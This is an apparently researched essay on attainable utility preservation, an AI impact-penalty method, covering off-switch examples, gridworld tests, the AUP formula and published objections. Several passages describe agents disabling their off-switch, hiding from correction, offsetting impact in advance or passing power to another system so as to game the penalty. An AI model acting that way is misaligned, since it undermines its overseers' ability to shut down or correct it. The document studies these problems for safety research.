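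Suppose the agent believes there is a 95% chance that the human will try to shut it off. If the agent does nothing, it can expect a score of 0.05 on each goal. If it disables the switch, it can expect 1 on each. The penalty for disabling the switch is 0.95, which scales to $0.95/0.5 = 1.9$. No goal is worth more than 1, so the agent leaves the switch alone. It also has a small reason not to shut itself down, since that would lower each attainable utility from 0.05 to 0, for a scaled penalty of 0.1.

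Turner then gives the agent a stronger motive. Its goal is now to reach the right square, and it is certain that the human will shut it off before it gets there. It still doesn't disable the switch. (The post repeats the figure of 1.9 here, but with certain shutdown the formula gives 2.)

The penalty for disabling the switch and the benefit of doing so are both smaller when shutdown is unlikely. At a 0.1% chance of shutdown, the scaled penalty is 0.002, but the agent can gain at most 0.001. If the human then unexpectedly reaches for the switch, shutdown becomes the new default and the scaled penalty rises to nearly 2.

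All of this depends on a small budget. With $N = 3$ and a 95% chance of shutdown, the scaled penalty would be about 0.63. An agent that could score 1 only by staying on would gain 0.95 by disabling the switch, so it would disable the switch. In Turner's general result, the agent accepts shutdown if the scaled penalty for avoiding it exceeds the extra utility the agent could get by staying on. He expected a cautious choice of $N$ to meet this condition almost always, and by a wide margin.

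### No free attainable utility

Turner also wanted to prove that an agent can't advance its own goal without incurring some penalty. His Theorem 1, "no free attainable utility", states that if an action changes the attainable utility of the agent's own goal compared with doing nothing, it must also change the attainable utility of at least one other goal.

According to the proof, if $a$ raises the agent's attainable utility, some high-scoring observation must have become more likely, and any other goal that gives this observation a high score gains too. A commenter objected that "high-scoring" isn't clearly defined. Making one favorable outcome more likely doesn't necessarily help a goal, because the same action can also make an unfavorable outcome more likely.

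The commenter offered a simpler construction. Let $u$ be 1 for every history in which the agent takes action $a$ at this step, and 0 for every history in which it does nothing. The attainable utility of $u$ is then 1 after $a$ and 0 after inaction. This proves the theorem without using the premise that $a$ affects the agent's own goal, so it works for any action other than the null action, however harmless.

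Shah thought the theorem "decidedly trivial" for utility functions over full histories, but he left open whether the same was true of Turner's functions, which score only part of a history. He read the theorem as showing a bias toward inaction rather than as evidence that the penalty measures impact. The commenter's construction supports this reading, because the goal "take action $a$ now" is unrelated to damage. The theorem also puts no lower limit on the size of the penalty.

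The guarantee does not hold if the auxiliary goals are a limited set. Shah imagined a world where breaking vases and flowerpots is irreversible and every auxiliary goal gives points only for intact vases and flowerpots. If they are all broken at the start, every attainable utility stays at 0 and no action is penalized. Turner agreed, but expected many finite sets to work in the real world because most goals depend on power.

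Scoring only part of a history can also miss a change in what the agent is able to achieve. Another commenter imagined an agent playing Go online against a friend. With one action, the agent replaces the friend's moves with those of a simple bot, while the screen still shows the friend's name. The agent can no longer beat its friend, but a utility function that scores only the later screens gives the same result as before. Turner expected a correction to the formula to fix this case.

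### Seven gridworlds

Turner tested the penalty in seven gridworlds to see whether it changes behavior in useful ways. The Vase test in this table differs from the conveyor-belt Vase gridworld that Krakovna and colleagues used.

| Gridworld | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| Sokoban (the Box puzzle) | Reach the goal without pushing the box into the corner |
| Vase | Reach the goal without breaking the vase |
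| Beware of Dog | Reach the goal without running over a moving dog |
| Burning Building | Break an obstacle only if the building is on fire |
| Sushi | Reach the goal without stopping a person from eating |
| Conveyor Belt | Rescue the vase but not the sushi, and don't put the vase back |
| Survival Incentive | Leave the off-switch alone, even though shutdown prevents it from reaching the goal |

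There was one simple auxiliary goal for each possible arrangement of the board. An agent that planned ahead with a perfect simulator passed all seven tests. In Beware of Dog, it waited until near the end of its plan to cross the dog's path. The penalty for each action assumes that the agent then stands still for the rest of the plan, and standing still in front of the dog would cause a collision.

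A tabular agent could only compare the results of waiting for one step, so it failed in Beware of Dog and Survival Incentive, where the harm or the shutdown comes later.

Turner thought only the Survival Incentive test showed the advantage of his method. He predicted that relative reachability would pass the other six tests and fail that one, since a shut-down agent can't reach any of the states it could reach at the start.

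### A simpler formula

Turner announced a simpler version in December 2018, in *Penalizing impact via attainable utility preservation*. The paper behind it dropped the paperclip device and the sum over all computable goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent this reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$:

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i \big|Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\big|}{\sum_i Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)}$$

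$R$ is the task reward and each $R_i$ is an auxiliary reward function. $Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ is the discounted reward the agent could collect under $R_i$ by taking $a$ and then acting as well as possible. The denominator is the total the agent could achieve on the auxiliary goals after doing nothing, so the fraction measures how much of that ability the action changes. The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and lowering it has much the same effect as raising $N$.

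This scaling makes $\lambda$ easier to interpret than Krakovna and colleagues' $\beta$. In these gridworlds, reaching the goal earns 1 point and ends the episode, after which the agent can't achieve any auxiliary goal, even partly. The fraction is therefore 1 and the agent receives $1 - \lambda$, so it never goes to the goal if $\lambda$ is above 1. A designer can start with $\lambda$ above 1 and lower it until the agent does its task.

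Each auxiliary reward function gave every state a random value between 0 and 1, and the standard setup used 30 such functions. Five were enough to prevent side effects in the puzzle with the box. Turner and colleagues took this as support for the idea that the ability to achieve one goal is correlated with the ability to achieve others. Such a correlation is easier to find in a gridworld, though, because there are few states and a random function values all of them, so losing access to several states affects almost every function.

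*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on the simpler formula. It replaces the Q-values with arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts $\lambda$ while the agent runs, which gives guarantees on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes.

### Why increases matter for the off-switch

Turner and colleagues compared their method with relative reachability and with versions of their own method with one design choice changed. Their five gridworlds were Options (the box), Damage (a person walking back and forth), Correction (the off-switch), Offset (the vase on the belt) and Interference (a pallet moving toward a person).

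| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AUP without a model | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, inaction since the start | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, decreases only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
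| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |

Turner had been right about relative reachability and the off-switch, but too optimistic about the conveyor belt. The version in this test used discounting and a baseline in which the agent had done nothing since the start, and together these create the offsetting problem.

The model-free version fails Correction because it looks only one step ahead. The agent has two steps to disable the switch. Suppose an auxiliary goal earns 1 point for every step the agent stays on. With a discount factor of 0.996, staying on forever is worth 250. If the agent does nothing on the first step, it could still disable the switch on the second, so by the paper's calculation the penalty for disabling it immediately is only 1. A rollout continues until the agent that did nothing is shut down, so the penalty is close to 250.

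The decrease-only version has rollouts but still fails in Correction. The agent is shut down by default there, so avoiding shutdown leaves it with more attainable utility than the baseline, and only decreases are penalized. Turner and colleagues argue that designers need to be able to correct an agent, for instance by switching off a factory robot that is painting vases the wrong color. Under a decrease-only penalty, the robot could hide in the factory without being penalized.

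Krakovna and colleagues show that relative reachability and attainable utility preservation both compare how much an agent could achieve in two situations, but differ in what they measure and in how they treat gains. Suppose there is one reward function for each state, worth 1 when the agent reaches that state and 0 otherwise, and that the agent can't reach the same state twice in an episode. The attainable utility of each function is then the reachability of its state. If the penalty also ignores increases, the result is relative reachability. Either method can penalize only decreases, or penalize both increases and decreases by taking the absolute value of the change.

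They tried all four combinations in the off-switch gridworld, with inaction since the start as the baseline. With either measure, the agent disabled the switch when only decreases were penalized, but not when changes in both directions were. So with this baseline, the agent's behavior depended on whether increases were penalized, not on whether the measure used states or goals. They had no results for the stepwise baseline, because their rollout method assumes a deterministic environment and this gridworld is not deterministic. Turner and colleagues partly fill that gap, since they tested a decrease-only agent with the stepwise baseline.

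The two groups got different results with the starting-state baseline. Krakovna and colleagues found that every penalty with this baseline kept the agent from disabling the switch, probably because disabling it is irreversible. Turner and colleagues' agent refrained only when the penalty weight $\lambda$ was above 1. The results may differ because Krakovna and colleagues tuned the weight for each penalty, while Turner and colleagues' comparison used $\lambda = 0.67$.

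Penalizing increases as well as decreases also makes the choice of baseline more important. When the baseline is inaction since the start, undiscounted relative reachability no longer passes the conveyor-belt test once it uses an absolute value. Rescuing the vase makes new states reachable, and these now add to the penalty until the agent puts the vase back on the belt.

Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five of their tests if it used the stepwise baseline and an absolute value. Attainable utility would still be more practical because it requires one set of learned values per auxiliary goal, while exact relative reachability requires a value for every pair of states.

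### A signal or an obstacle

Krakovna was not sure that penalizing increases was a good idea. In a comment on Turner's post, she agreed that it counteracts the incentive to gain power, but warned that it could "cripple" the agent by making it settle for worse solutions than it needs to for safety. The 2019 paper repeats the concern that penalizing increases can get in the way of desirable changes.

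Her example was the off-switch in Survival Incentive. The button could be a signal from a supervisor, which the agent should leave alone, or an ordinary obstacle that happens to stop the agent, which it should disable. The gridworld looks the same in both cases, so the agent would need more information about where the obstacle came from to behave correctly in each.

Turner's result about shutdown applies to anything that might disable the agent, which he considered an advantage because it weakens the drive for self-preservation in general. A warehouse robot in the path of a falling shelf is therefore penalized for stepping aside in the same way as for disabling its off-switch. In both cases the robot would stop working by default, and avoiding that raises its attainable utility for almost every goal.

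## Objections: gaming the penalty, and whether a safe agent could be useful

The agents in the gridworlds were too simple to look for loopholes. A more capable agent that maximizes reward minus penalty gains as much from lowering the penalty by one point as from earning one more point on its task. Commenters in 2018 worried that such an agent could keep its measured impact low while changing a great deal, and that a penalty strict enough to prevent this would leave the agent unable to do anything useful.

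### Compensation arranged in advance

With Turner's penalty, an agent can't gain by undoing its work afterwards, because undoing it only adds to the total penalty. The agent can get around this by setting up the compensation beforehand, which is called *ex ante* offsetting. In Turner's example, one button press makes a device take the vase off the conveyor belt and then put it back. The agent collects the reward for the rescue, and a penalty measured after the device has finished compares two worlds in which the vase is broken.

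It is hard to say which offsets are wrong. One commenter imagined a system whose plan for cooling a data center would double the nitrogen concentration in the atmosphere. The commenter wanted the system to build machines to bring the nitrogen back to normal if it could do so easily. Turner found this reasonable as long as nothing went wrong with the machines, but he didn't want a clever offset to make a high-impact plan look harmless. He also doubted that anyone could cleanly separate an action's effects from the effects of compensating for it. Krakovna's later example of an agent that should close the door behind itself raises the same difficulty.

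### Armstrong's symmetry argument

In September 2018, Stuart Armstrong objected to how the penalty is defined. Turner's utility functions score sequences of actions and observations rather than the state of the world. Suppose the agent has two possible first actions besides the null action ∅: $a_{\text{idle}}$, which changes nothing, and $a_{\text{big}}$, which disrupts the world enormously without changing the agent's later observations. From the second step on, all three actions have the same effect.

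Let $\sigma$ be the operation that swaps $a_{\text{idle}}$ and $a_{\text{big}}$ wherever either appears as the first action in a history. Every utility function $u$ then has a partner $u^\sigma$, which gives each history the score that $u$ gives to the swapped history. Since the observations are equally likely after either action,

$$Q_{u^\sigma}(a_{\text{big}}) = Q_u(a_{\text{idle}}), \qquad Q_{u^\sigma}(\varnothing) = Q_u(\varnothing)$$

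The penalty is a sum over all computable utility functions, so it includes every partner. Replacing each function with its partner gives

$$\text{Penalty}(a_{\text{big}}) = \sum_u 2^{-\ell(u^\sigma)}\,\big|Q_u(\varnothing) - Q_u(a_{\text{idle}})\big| \approx \text{Penalty}(a_{\text{idle}})$$

The last step assumes that $u$ and $u^\sigma$ have programs of about the same length. If describing the swap takes $c$ extra bits, the two penalties could differ by a factor of up to $2^c$, which is about a thousand for ten bits. But this factor doesn't depend on how much damage $a_{\text{big}}$ does, so the argument still holds.

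A goal that tracks the world would distinguish the two actions. For example, if the agent's own goal is its best estimate of how many paperclips exist, it will know that $a_{\text{big}}$ changes that number. Armstrong agreed that a set of auxiliary goals chosen to track important features of the world would solve the problem. But this would bring back the long list of measurements from his earlier work with Levinstein, and Turner had hoped to define impact without anyone having to choose what to measure.

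Armstrong also found a case where the penalty is too large. Suppose an action switches on a scrambler that permutes the agent's later actions by a rule the agent knows. The agent can compensate perfectly, so the outside world need not change. But the penalty is huge, because it is calculated as if the agent will follow its programmed "do nothing" plan, which the scrambler turns into a string of arbitrary actions. Turner replied that the agent really had lost its ability to follow the plan. Armstrong accepted that the error probably wouldn't cause bad behavior, but took it as a sign that the formula measures something subtly different from impact.

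### Intent verification

*Towards a New Impact Measure* had already described a tactic like the one in Armstrong's argument, along with delaying an impact until the penalty no longer applies. Turner answered these tactics with a rule called *intent verification*. An agent that is only pursuing its goal should take only actions that help with it, so the rule adds a penalty of 1.01 to any action that doesn't strictly increase the attainable utility of the agent's own goal, compared with doing nothing. No task earns more than 1, so the agent never chooses a plan that contains such an action. Setting up a way around the penalty should take at least one step that contributes nothing to the task.

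This version requires small actions. If one action can be as large as "go to the store and buy food", a useful action could include an evasive step. For that case, Turner suggested letting the agent choose only between doing nothing and taking the action that an unrestrained maximizer of its goal would take. The maximizer has no penalty to evade, so it wouldn't take evasive steps. The ordinary penalty would stop the agent once the maximizer's plan became too disruptive.

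Armstrong replied that genuine low-impact plans also contain steps that don't help with the goal. For example, a coffee-making robot gives up a little coffee-making to avoid crushing a baby. If the actions are small enough, any plan that falls short of the maximum score includes some that lower the attainable score, so the rule can't distinguish restraint from evasion of the penalty.

Turner answered that making one paperclip is still better than making none, and that a robot that crushed a baby might be shut off. Armstrong pointed out that avoiding the baby is then just the best way to get coffee. In response to the paperclip point, he imagined a machine that makes paperclips to order. The agent asks for one, and a prompt appears for it to confirm that it doesn't want more. Confirming is the low-impact choice but a poor move for an agent that values paperclips. Intent verification forbids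 confirming if the prompt stays open, because an agent that does nothing can still ask for more later.

Another commenter noticed a related problem. In a deterministic world that the agent fully understands, starting a plan now is no better than starting it one step later, so intent verification blocks the plan until the last moment when it can still fully succeed. Turner agreed, but thought such worlds would be uncommon. He said it was an open question how far gentle plans could satisfy the rule, and asked for suggestions on relaxing it. Armstrong's argument seems stronger, because the rule evaluates actions only by the agent's own goal, and by that standard restraint is also a waste.

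Rohin Shah was dissatisfied with the pattern of these discussions, in which he would point out something strange about the penalty and Turner would reply that another component took care of it. In his comments on the post, Shah said he would change his mind if Turner could show that the proposal covers all possible cases, but not merely because nobody could think of a counterexample.

### A penalty that permits nothing

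Shah's main criticism was about usefulness. Shortly before proposing his method, Turner had listed 16 properties that a good impact measure should have. It should work for any goal and in any computable environment, without relying on human values or on a particular way of representing the world. The penalty should grow with the size and irreversibility of the impact. The measure shouldn't make the agent harder to correct, encourage offsetting, or cause clinginess or scapegoating. Designers should be able to know the maximum impact before they switch the agent on. In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, Turner ticked every item, where a tick meant anything from "probably true" to "provably true". He ticked "plausibly efficient" but admitted that he didn't know how to make the method tractable without losing the other properties.

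Shah observed that a constant penalty of 1.01 for every action except inaction also meets every requirement on the list except that the measure be natural. An agent with this penalty never does anything. The list requires the penalty to grow with the size of the impact, which a constant doesn't do, but Shah counted this requirement as met because he took its purpose to be keeping the agent from higher-impact actions, and this penalty never allows one. Nothing on the list required the agent to be able to do its job.

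Turner said he was thinking about adding one. He had focused on ruling out bad actions and expected that loosening the penalty later wouldn't be too hard. Shah thought the problem went deeper, and doubted that any impact measure could be objective (independent of human values), safe (able to prevent every catastrophe) and useful all at once. He hadn't proved this, but he wanted every new proposal to explain why it was an exception.

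He used the example of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players. If people had cared enormously about human superiority at Go, building it would have been a catastrophe. A measure that contains no information about human values can't distinguish that world from ours, so it must either forbid AlphaGo in both or allow it in both. Turner replied that people's goals aren't like this, and that real catastrophes destroy the ability to achieve many different goals, whereas people could switch off a Go program and carry on. Wei Dai, another commenter, suggested that a more plausible goal of the same form would be never to cause an instance of extreme suffering, even in a computer simulation. Turner conceded that impact measures do nothing about suffering inside an agent's own computations, which he considered a separate problem.

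### Approval through the off-switch

Turner argued that his method would respond to human values without having to learn them. As in the off-switch example, any action that changes the probability of shutdown incurs a penalty. If people commit to switching the agent off when it behaves badly, the agent has a reason to avoid actions they would disapprove of.

The same mechanism could also stop the agent from working. Shah suggested that people might be used to the paperclip action that sets the unit of impact, while every other action makes them slightly more likely to turn the agent off. Suppose this unit is 0.001, the budget is 10 units, and the agent could score 1 on every auxiliary goal if it stays on. An action that raises the chance of shutdown by two percentage points then has a penalty of 0.02. Dividing by $10 \times 0.001$ gives a scaled penalty of 2, which is more than any task can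 earn. Turner acknowledged the problem and replied that the effect on shutdown should be closer to zero for actions people approve of.

The incentive is also weaker than an incentive to win approval. An action that pleases people and makes shutdown two percentage points less likely incurs the same penalty as one that makes it two points more likely, so the penalty gives the agent a reason to keep the chance of shutdown unchanged. Turner noted that the agent might still do small bad things if it was practically sure that nobody would find out. Shah added that an agent with this incentive wouldn't stop an asteroid, even if it knew that people wanted it to. He also argued that if the method's safety depended on approval, the method would no longer be independent of human values. Turner disagreed, because the designer doesn't have to supply any information about those values.

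### A bucket of water

Armstrong made the case for including some human values with a thought experiment about a robot that has to cross a shallow pool. A bucket of water stands at the edge, and its mix of salts differs slightly from the pool's. The fastest route kicks the bucket into the pool. Whether the robot can undo this depends on what people care about:

- If only the amount of water matters, the robot can refill the bucket from the pool.
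- If someone has balanced the salts for an industrial process, restoring the mixture takes a lot of work.
- If it is the water from the last bath that someone's late husband took, nothing can replace it.

Always walking around the bucket doesn't solve the general problem, because nearly every action is irreversible according to some utility function. A robot that avoided all such actions would do nothing. Armstrong concluded that an impact measure needs some information about human preferences to determine when kicking the bucket is forbidden, allowed or required.

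Turner responded that his method doesn't depend on literal reversibility. He said the robot would go around the bucket because kicking it over would disturb most attainable utilities, and that the important thing is for the robot not to take power away from people. Another commenter argued that attainable utility would handle the salts quite well. For most goals that use the water, the loss is roughly the cost of making the mixture again, so the penalty rises with that cost. This works for the industrial bucket but not for the husband's bathwater, which is valuable to one person and useless for almost every other goal.

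Krakovna took a middle position. If the robot is crossing the pool to put out a fire, the designer can lower the penalty weight. If the water is precious, the designer can give more weight to the states or goals that involve it. Some of those weights might come from the starting state, since people have already arranged the world partly to their liking. She thought an impact measure could depend on human values, provided it needed less information about them than full value learning, which tries to learn everything people want. Armstrong said he fully agreed. People with very different values can agree on what counts as low impact, so a measure needs information about only part of what they value.

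This seems the most defensible answer to Shah, although it gives up the "objective" part of his trio. How much information a measure would need is then an empirical question.

### Testing the penalty outside small gridworlds

In April 2019, Krakovna listed her doubts about whether impact measures would work in the real world. Things that people don't care about, such as heat and the positions of air molecules, might dominate the penalty. An agent that can't perceive air molecules would avoid this, but it might then also fail to notice poisonous gas. She also worried about butterfly effects, because even a different route to work may change which people are born. If the penalty ignores effects that are hard to predict, the agent has a reason to cause harm in unpredictable ways. Krakovna thought that unless researchers overcame these problems, a penalty would block harmless and harmful actions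 alike, and making an agent safe would greatly reduce its capability. She suggested trying impact measures in richer environments, such as Atari games.

In 2020, Turner, Neale Ratzlaff and Prasad Tadepalli tested attainable utility preservation in SafeLife, a set of large, randomly generated levels based on Conway's Game of Life, where patterns of cells on a grid grow, move or die by fixed rules. The agent's task is to create or remove certain patterns, and it causes side effects when it disturbs other patterns. The penalty used a single randomly generated auxiliary goal. The agent still completed its tasks and avoided many of the side effects that an agent without the penalty caused, though its performance was modestly lower.

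The SafeLife experiment is the best evidence against the fear that the penalty leaves an agent useless. Turner wrote in 2020 that two years earlier he would have thought it crazy to expect so much from preserving the ability to pursue one random goal. But SafeLife has no heat or air molecules to dominate the penalty, and nobody in it tries to switch the agent off. An agent trained on such levels also doesn't search for ways around the penalty, so the experiment doesn't answer Armstrong's objection.

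### Later judgments

In 2019, Oliver Habryka explained why Turner had received a research grant. He said he valued Turner's way of working, but thought impact measures were very unlikely to bring much progress on the core problems of AI alignment. Turner quoted the remark in *Best reasons for pessimism about impact measures* (2019) and asked other researchers for their own reasons for pessimism.

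Wei Dai expected the measures to work in toy models but thought that real side effects were too complex to capture. He saw attainable utility preservation as aiming only to prevent catastrophes, so a safe agent could still do a lot of ordinary damage. He therefore thought it would be worth using only for work that lowers the risk of human extinction, not for designing a better widget. Another researcher, Vaniver, objected that impact measures don't split alignment into smaller independent problems, because the agent behaves well only if the designer has specified both the goal and the penalty correctly. Vaniver did credit relative reachability with showing how much human judgment a useful description of states must contain.

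Daniel Filan noted that the heat from a running computer alters the weather, which changes when people do things and therefore whom they meet and which children they have. To ignore these effects, an impact measure would have to represent the world very much as people do when they judge outcomes. Getting that representation might take as much human input as value learning, in which case designers could use value learning directly. Filan called this more an impression than a belief. He later reviewed *Towards a New Impact Measure* and was, on balance, against including it in a collection of the best LessWrong posts of 2018. Another reviewer wrote that Turner had taken impact measures much further than had seemed possible.

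In his own review, Turner said he had explained the idea badly. He now considered the pursuit of power the worst part of goal-directed behavior, and proposed penalizing an agent for becoming more able to achieve *its own* goal, with no other auxiliary goals. A commenter objected that the agent could hand its power to a second system while leaving its own measured ability unchanged, which is close to Armstrong's objection. Turner thought some equation would get around this, but he wasn't sure.

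By the end of February 2020, Turner was "not that excited" about using impact measures to restrain advanced AI. He thought competition would push developers to drop a safety measure that slowed them down, and the first to drop it or set it too loosely could undo everyone else's caution. He was also thinking of a scenario Paul Christiano raised in 2018, in which many AI systems gradually change the world until people no longer understand or control where it is going. It isn't clear how limiting the impact of any single agent would prevent that. Turner still valued the research because it clarified what power and impact are.

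In July 2020, Turner added a note to his list of 16 properties saying that he no longer endorsed this way of grading impact measures. In a later note on the 2018 proposal, he withdrew a more basic assumption, that a reward function specifies an agent's goal. He now thinks that rewards during training strengthen some of a system's patterns of computation and weaken others. A system trained with an impact penalty may therefore not be trying to minimize the penalty. This weakens both Turner's guarantees and Armstrong's objection, since they assume an agent that maximizes the formula exactly as written.
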